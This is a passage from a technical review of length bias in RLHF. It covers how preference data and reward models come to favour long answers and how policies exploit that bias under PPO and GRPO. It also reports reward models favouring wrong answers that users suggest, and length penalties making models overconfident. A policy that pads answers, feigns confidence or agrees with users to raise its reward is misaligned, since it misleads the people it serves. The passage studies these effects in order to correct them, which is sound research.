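A reward model's preference for long answers begins in its training labels, where the longer answer is more often the preferred one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, three datasets meant to teach helpfulness. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, with prompts designed to make one reply better than the other. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite a similar estimate for Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots,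 where simply preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of people's votes.

These preferences for longer responses are slight, but the reward models trained on the data were strongly biased towards length. Singhal and colleagues trained one on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, then used it to score eight responses to each prompt. The average correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT even though its labels favoured longer responses the least.

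### How a slight tilt becomes a strong correlation

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A correlation reflects how much of the variation in reward goes with length, not how large that variation is. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time and that nothing else about the answers predicts their choices. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the longer answer's reward is higher by

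$$\log\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

The gap is small and due entirely to length. Optimising this reward with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. A policy that initially wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the longer one 91% of the time.

Real reward models also learn things other than length. If the reward is the sum of a length part and an unrelated part with the same variance, its correlation with length is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, about what Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT. Their WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out labels, only 5.8 points better than always choosing the longer answer, so it had probably learned little besides length. But a reward model can learn more than length and still correlate strongly with it. The RLCD reward model beat the same rule by 17 points, and its rewards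 had a correlation of 0.67 with length.

To see which pairs were responsible, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data. After every pass except the first, they recorded the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's for each training pair. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero, so the models had learned almost nothing from them. In the remaining pairs, the models confidently favoured one response, usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred one. A small set of easy pairs, in which the preferred response happens to be longer, may therefore shape the reward far more than their number suggests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a more general effect, in which easily measured features survive when training combines many criteria into a single score.

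Moving to a 13-billion-parameter base model raised accuracy only slightly, while the type of preference made more difference. When a reward model was trained on harmlessness comparisons, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO against this model did not lengthen responses. The bias towards long answers therefore seems to come from judgements of helpfulness, not from reward modelling itself.

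### When a longer answer is a better one

Some of the correlation with length is justified, since informative answers tend to be long. Lamparth and colleagues review several attempts to separate this part from bias. Hu and colleagues (2025) separated how desirable a response is from how much information it carries, and found that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content. Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed a length correction called FiMi-RM, found that the reward from an uncorrected model rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens, which would fit diminishing returns from extra words. Length can also be a sign of a poor answer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge and elaborate more when uncertain, and that they recall fewer facts in these wordier answers.

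No method completely separates informative length from padding. Researchers can hold an answer's correctness fixed and vary only its wording, but this works best in subjects such as arithmetic, where a correct answer can be almost any length. Comparing policies at equal average length removes the advantage of writing more, but also any credit a policy deserves for learning when a longer answer is needed. A third approach assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length and counts any remaining relationship as bias.

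Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual measure of a reward model, is also hard to interpret here. Those labels normally have the same length bias as the training labels, so a correction that removed only unjustified credit for length would probably still reduce accuracy somewhat. A fall in accuracy may mean that the reward model has lost real information about quality, or only that it no longer shares the raters' bias.

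### Changing the training pairs

The most direct fix is to remove the length bias from the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of ten tokens. For each size of difference, they discarded surplus pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, so that length alone no longer predicted the label.

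They also tried adding pairs in which they labelled a response that had lost its comparison as preferred over a winning response to a different prompt. The winning response may be better written, but it answers the wrong question, so the reward model has to learn relevance. The method is not designed to target length, but because winning responses tend to be longer, the added pairs probably favour short answers slightly.

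A third intervention kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the data, in case a few easy examples were corrupting the rest. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
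| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and PPO against it failed. On Stack, balancing also reduced accuracy, but the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and language-model annotators preferred it to the standard policy 57% of the time. Such annotators often favour longer answers, so a win for much shorter ones is fairly convincing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons. Other features that go with length, such as detail, may still have predicted which answer was preferred there, even after the counts were equal.

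The mismatched pairs roughly halved the WebGPT correlation and reduced the others by about a third, with no loss of accuracy. The benefit to policies varied by dataset. On WebGPT, responses fell from 230 tokens to 139 with no clear change in preference. On Stack, the policy won 58% of comparisons with no change in length. On RLCD, responses grew from 94 tokens to 112 and the policy won 44% of comparisons. Training on low-confidence pairs produced no policy that beat the standard one.

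Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, tested balancing again on WebGPT, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. However, the policy won just 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so balancing shortened responses instead of only stopping them from growing.

### A reward model with a separate output for length

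Balancing throws data away. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all of it and gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality, $r^Q$, and one for length, $r^L$. Both are linear functions of the same internal features, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An additional loss pushes them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

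Here $L$ is the response's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss is lowest when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output has a perfect one. Another term pushes the weight vectors of the two outputs towards being perpendicular, and normalising the weights stops the model from satisfying both terms by setting the quality weights to zero. The length output is meant to capture the raters' preference for long answers, so developers discard it after training and use only $r^Q$ as the reward.

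The experiments used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked, with both the reward model and the policy based on Vicuna-7B. The preferred response was longer in 66% of the test pairs. Kendall's rank correlation between length and reward was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the debiased one, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

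With the correction, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on test pairs where raters had preferred the longer response. It rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one, which is still worse than chance. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the corrected model picked it in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model. The corrected model can favour longer responses despite the near-zero correlation because the training loss measures correlation over batches that mix prompts. Longer answers to the same prompt can still score higher on average if prompts that call for long answers receive lower scores overall.

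Policies trained on the quality output nevertheless did better than policies trained on the ordinary reward when compared at the same length. GPT-4, as judge, gave them higher scores at average lengths of 210 tokens and above, under both PPO and another reinforcement learning algorithm. In *ODIN*, eight college students also compared policies matched for average length, using 60 prompts per matched group. They preferred the two-output method at all three lengths, by a larger margin as length increased. Bu and colleagues found no such advantage in their own implementation on WebGPT, where the policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 31%. But they compared the policies after the same number of training steps, when the corrected one averaged 206 tokens and the other 261, so their result does not show how the policies compare at equal length.

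Bu and colleagues' method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so the reward can still favour length when a prompt needs detail. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with responses of 228 tokens. The figures come from a single run, but they fit the idea that length is useful evidence for some prompts and not for others. Data balancing and the original two-output model had both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

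### Subtracting the effect of length after training

Many developers use reward models that someone else trained, and retraining may not be an option. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead adjust the scores. They treat each reward as a calibrated part plus a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate $b$, they regress reward on length locally over a large set of scored responses. For a response of 1,000 characters, they fit a line to the rewards of responses of similar length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and use the line's value at 1,000 as the estimate. They then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. Subtracting the estimate from each response's reward shows how much better or worse it scored than others of its length. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

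The method assumes that responses have the same true quality, on average, at every length. If longer responses in the sample really are better, the regression treats that advantage as bias and removes it.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs in which the better answer is known. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version, which subtracted a fixed penalty per character before the regression, raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average, though a few models lost up to about a point. The fixed penalty alone left an average correlation of 0.21, partly because one penalty can't suit reward models that use different scales.

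They also used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt. They measured the result with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would beat a fixed opponent if both wrote equally long answers. Compared with the original rewards, calibrated rewards raised this win rate by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

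One weakness is that the regression pools responses to all prompts, whereas best-of-$n$ and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose that two answers to a simple question have 100 and 200 words and a reward of 2 each, while two answers to a harder one have 300 and 400 words and a reward of 3 each. Length does not affect the reward within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points still rises by 0.004 per word. Subtracting it creates a preference for short answers, with the longer answer to each question scoring 0.4 below the shorter one.

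### Newer reward models and activation probes

Developers of recent reward models curated their training data to avoid a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had worked. It examined three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

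Their test used grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they took one correct and one incorrect solution from those attempts. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then rewrote each correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

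All five models showed a significant gap. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the solutions had their original lengths, but chose the correct one far more often when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Penalising padding is reasonable, but it should not lead a model to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

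The direction of the bias also depends on the responses being scored, so a single figure for a reward model's length bias can be misleading. Fein and colleagues describe Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model as overcorrected, but its rewards correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2.

Their repair works on activations, the internal numbers that the network computes while processing a response. Let $h$ be the vector of activations at the last token, from which the final layer computes the reward. They average $h$ over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise correct ones, and scale the difference to unit length to get a probe $p$, the direction in which activations change as a solution gets longer. They then remove that direction from every response:

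$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the reward changes by $-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. Long answers lose reward if the reward model favours verbosity, because $w\cdot p$ is positive, and gain reward if the model is overcorrected, because $w\cdot p$ is negative. The same operation can therefore correct either bias without anyone having to identify which one a model has.

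The probe narrowed the gaps on the mathematics problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues count as no meaningful loss because the drop is within five points. That margin is generous, since five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on the same benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

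Correction worked better for some other biases than for others. Phrasing a correct answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and a probe for uncertainty lessened this penalty. Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Reward models still favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases are too entangled with useful information for a linear correction, though most of their tests used questions with checkable answers.

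Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the probe, compared it with the regression method. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The table gives the correlation between length and reward within a prompt, averaged over prompts, and the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected reward model's choices.

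| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With probe | With regression | Win rate, probe | Win rate, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

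Across all prompts together, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. On mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

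The differences in win rate are small, and the comparison was not quite even. The researchers used the regression with the same settings for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues provide an adjustable strength for data that break their assumption. The regression had worked well in the earlier DPO experiments, but those used older reward models, most of which strongly favoured long answers, and Huang and colleagues found that it helped most where the bias was largest. The probe did not reliably improve results either, since it made the Allen Institute model's choices worse.

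### When a length correction creates a different bias

Even if a correction removes the reward for length, training still pushes the policy to raise its score, and other imperfect features remain in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation may then shift to one of those features, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Expressed confidence is a likely candidate because many reward models already score confident answers higher, and a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words.

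They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using the Skywork Llama model as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each response's reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. The trained models then answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with a stated confidence for each answer, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

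| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the model became more confident while giving more wrong answers, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem. The model's tendency to abandon its answers when a user objected did not change significantly.

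The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but it is weaker evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence in particular. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 0.15, and Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the policy earned more reward through confident wording. The interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests large differences between seeds. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

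There was also little length exploitation to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the setup capped them at 256. The weaker penalty brought the average length back to about where it started, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were uncertain. Only the stronger penalty, which made responses shorter than they had been before training, did clear harm. The result may therefore be better evidence about excessive penalties than about corrections that merely stop length from growing.

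Researchers test corrections on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which score a fixed set of responses, but an optimised policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy, with the same reward model, correction and test set. Every benchmark score is identical across the cases, but after optimisation one policy has improved without drifting on an unrelated feature, another has improved but drifted, a third has got worse because of drift, and the fourth has got worse without it. The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

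Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, including the regression and the probe in their own comparison. Twelve others produced better policies by the measure their developers chose, but the developers had not checked enough other features to know whether a new bias had appeared. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward, with best-of-$n$ or a short reinforcement learning run, from at least two different starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with users alongside correctness. A correction that passes this test could still have moved the bias to a feature that nobody measured.

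## Length growth under online reinforcement learning

A reward model's bias toward long answers affects a policy only once the policy trains against it. If longer answers tend to score higher, PPO makes the policy more likely to begin another sentence where it would otherwise have stopped. The next batch of answers is then slightly longer, and the unchanged reward model again gives the longest ones the highest scores.

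Singhal and colleagues measured this growth in 2023 with the three reward models described above, starting from instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models. After 150 to 200 steps of PPO, the mean answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so nearly all the Stack answers must have reached the limit and would probably have grown longer without it.

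Longer answers were not always worse. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the WebGPT policy before PPO gave only a wrong option, paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and also discussed the other three mixtures. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO and a long paragraph afterwards, attributing this mostly to choice and comfort.

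### How much of the reward gain came from length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into length buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in mean reward after PPO within each bucket, then averaged these changes, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. This average, called the non-length reward gain, estimates how much the reward would have risen if answer lengths had stayed the same.

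An invented example with 100 answers from each policy and two buckets shows the calculation.

| Answer length | Before PPO | After PPO | Change in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 answers, mean reward 0 | 20 answers, mean reward 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 answers, mean reward 1.0 | 80 answers, mean reward 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All answers | mean reward 0.2 | mean reward 0.9 | 0.7 |

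The reward rose by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 among answers of the same length. Therefore, only about 14% of the gain (0.1/0.7) was independent of length. The rest came from writing more long answers, which already scored well.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
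| Non-length share, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. On Stack, a high share of the improvement did not come from length, which may partly be because answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The exact shares may be imprecise. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets had enough of both to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore added runs with a stronger KL penalty, whose answers overlapped more. The buckets also mix answers to different prompts. Before training, a 200-token answer probably came from a question that needed that length, but afterwards it could come from almost any question. Finally, the method attributes all the reward gained by moving to a longer bucket to length, even where the extra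 text was useful.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded length directly:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side. One set of runs kept the usual KL penalty and another dropped it. A further baseline drew eight answers from the policy before PPO and kept the longest. The table gives mean length in tokens and the win rate against the policy before PPO, as judged by language models.

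| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. With 500 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the two rewards could be sampling noise. A win rate of 58% after PPO is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything about content from a reward model, since a reward based only on length can produce the same result.

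Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%, so training had changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat things, but repetitive text is improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty pushes the policy towards adding description instead. The weaker WebGPT and RLCD results without the penalty fit this explanation, although those answers were also much longer.

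A learned reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers grow, but the length reward, with a target of 156 tokens, falls to zero at 312. The experiment shows that moderately longer answers, from a policy kept near its starting point, can account for most of PPO's measured gain on these datasets. It doesn't show that unlimited lengthening would do the same, and it didn't directly compare the policies trained on the two rewards.

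### Interventions during PPO and what they cost

Singhal and colleagues also tried four ways to restrain length during training without changing the reward model. First, they raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Second, they subtracted reward in proportion to length. Third, they replaced answers longer than a threshold, set 24 tokens above roughly the starting average, with others from the batch. Fourth, they rescaled rewards using running estimates of their mean and standard deviation, a technique meant to stabilise training. The table again gives mean length, but the win rate is now against standard PPO.

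| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. Every successful run earned less reward than standard PPO and still produced longer answers than the starting policy. The best results were on WebGPT, where reward scaling almost halved answer length compared with standard PPO, with no clear loss in win rate. On RLCD, the same technique lowered the win rate by nine points.

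The stronger KL penalty had much the effect that Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. It kept the policy closer to its starting point and reduced the reward gain, but length still accounted for 85% of that gain on WebGPT, and for a similar share as under the weaker penalty on Stack and RLCD. It did not shorten the answers on RLCD.

### GRPO with a modern reward model

These experiments used early open models, but newer reward models can still make a policy verbose. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, which Fein and colleagues described as overcorrected. They trained for 400 steps on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from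 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model with a smaller policy and saw hardly any growth in length. However, they capped length at 256 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 4,096, and a short cap can hide a reward model's bias toward longer responses.

Li and colleagues' remedy, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

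$$\hat{R} = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its GRPO group, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly length reduces the reward. With $\alpha = 0.33$, which Li and colleagues used for mathematics, halving an average-length answer with an original reward of 0.9 raises its reward from 0.68 to 0.77. Halving one with an original reward of 0.1 adds only about 0.01. If the penalty were subtracted instead, halving either answer would add the same amount, so a policy could gain by shortening bad answers without improving them. In their tests, subtractive penalties of several strengths all cut length quickly and lowered the task reward.

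Dividing by the group's average length adapts the penalty to the prompt. A 2,000-token answer loses little reward if the other answers to that prompt are just as long, but more if they average 500 tokens. The penalty only favours shorter answers over longer ones to the same prompt, so it doesn't increase if all the answers in a group grow by the same proportion.

Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that an answer with the group's highest reward and average length keeps an advantage of at least zero after rescaling. They pick the largest value that meets this condition in nearly every group during a short trial at the start of training. They leave out groups where every answer has the highest reward and lengths differ, because the condition fails there.

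For chat, this procedure gave an $\alpha$ of just 0.00133, so doubling an average-length answer reduces its reward by about 0.13%. Even this small penalty can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li and colleagues' reward is a sigmoid of the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's. Once most answers score well above the reference, their rewards are all close to 1, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference due to length. This would also explain why answers grew and then shrank during training with GR3.

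| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

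With GR3, the larger model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed almost the same length. Plain GRPO scored lower with answers twice as long, even though Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length and any preference for long answers among the judges would have helped it. This is good evidence that most of the added text was unnecessary. The smaller model's results are more worrying. GRPO raised its Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate by six, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have counted the run as a success.

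GR3's chat results suggest that a policy can learn from a length-biased reward model without becoming verbose, although they cover only one model family and one reward model. Like the corrections to reward models, GR3 does not address the other biases in the reward.

### Length control in recent NVIDIA models

NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models describe the same growth in larger training pipelines. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), length can rise rapidly during RLHF, but most of the increase is in the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. The reward model scores only the final answer, so NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking. NVIDIA's length control also compares answers within a group and gives a brevity bonus only to good ones. This method cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

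*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports growth in final answers as well as reasoning. Stronger length penalties controlled this growth, but alternately tightening and loosening them gave better accuracy at low verbosity. RLHF can also shorten responses, as it did in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) without a KL penalty. NVIDIA capped responses at 12,000 tokens and did not use overlong filtering, the common practice of excluding responses that hit the cap from training.

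### Growth that comes from the loss

Answers can also grow when the reward has no preference for length, because of how an algorithm averages its loss. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Leaving out clipping and the KL term, response $y_i$ with advantage $A_i$ contributes this to the gradient:

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}) = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

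Suppose that two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens, each token receives a weight of −0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, each receives −0.001, so training discourages the longer answer only a tenth as strongly per token. Among correct answers, training encourages the short ones more strongly. Over many updates, the policy should learn to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

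*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. It divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's own length, and it stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Neither the response length nor the standard deviation appears as a divisor when one derives the gradient of expected reward.

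The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so answers earned nothing for length itself. Answers grew along with the reward under both versions, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Some of the growth under GRPO therefore came from its loss function, though not all of it.

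*RL in Name Only* (2025) also traces the effect to incorrect answers. In its experiments, a simpler method that likewise spreads the advantage over the tokens produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained only on correct ones.

The bias is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's published objective doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the length growth they measured. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, because their PPO runs against a harmlessness reward model did not lengthen answers. It also doesn't readily explain the doubling in Li and colleagues' chat experiments, since the GRPO objective they give does not divide by response length.

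Researchers disagree about how much the division matters in practice. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider it fairly unimportant in GRPO, where updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a variant that decides whether to clip an update for a whole response instead of for each token. In practice, GSPO discards more of the updates from wrong answers, so the updates from correct answers dominate, and these favour shorter responses. With only the loss changed, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

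*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. The argument applies to versions that don't divide by response length, so that every token carries its response's full advantage. Because advantages in a group sum to zero, the net push towards length then depends on which kind of answer is longer. In a small test on the first 100 problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is only weak support for the original account, because the problems a policy still gets wrong as it improves tend to be the harder ones, which need longer answers anyway.

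If an algorithm removes the division and averages over all the tokens in a group, long responses carry more weight, and wrong answers are often longer. In a group with eight correct answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, the wrong answers supply two-thirds of the tokens. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging over all tokens with averaging within each response first, using two models and two mathematics datasets. Averaging over all tokens gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model slightly higher peak accuracy. Averaging within each response first gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model higher accuracy at the end of training, by 1.2 points on one dataset and 2.7 on the other.

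The proposed rule averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. It had the highest final accuracy of the three rules in three of the four settings, though most of the differences were small.

### When longer reasoning is useful

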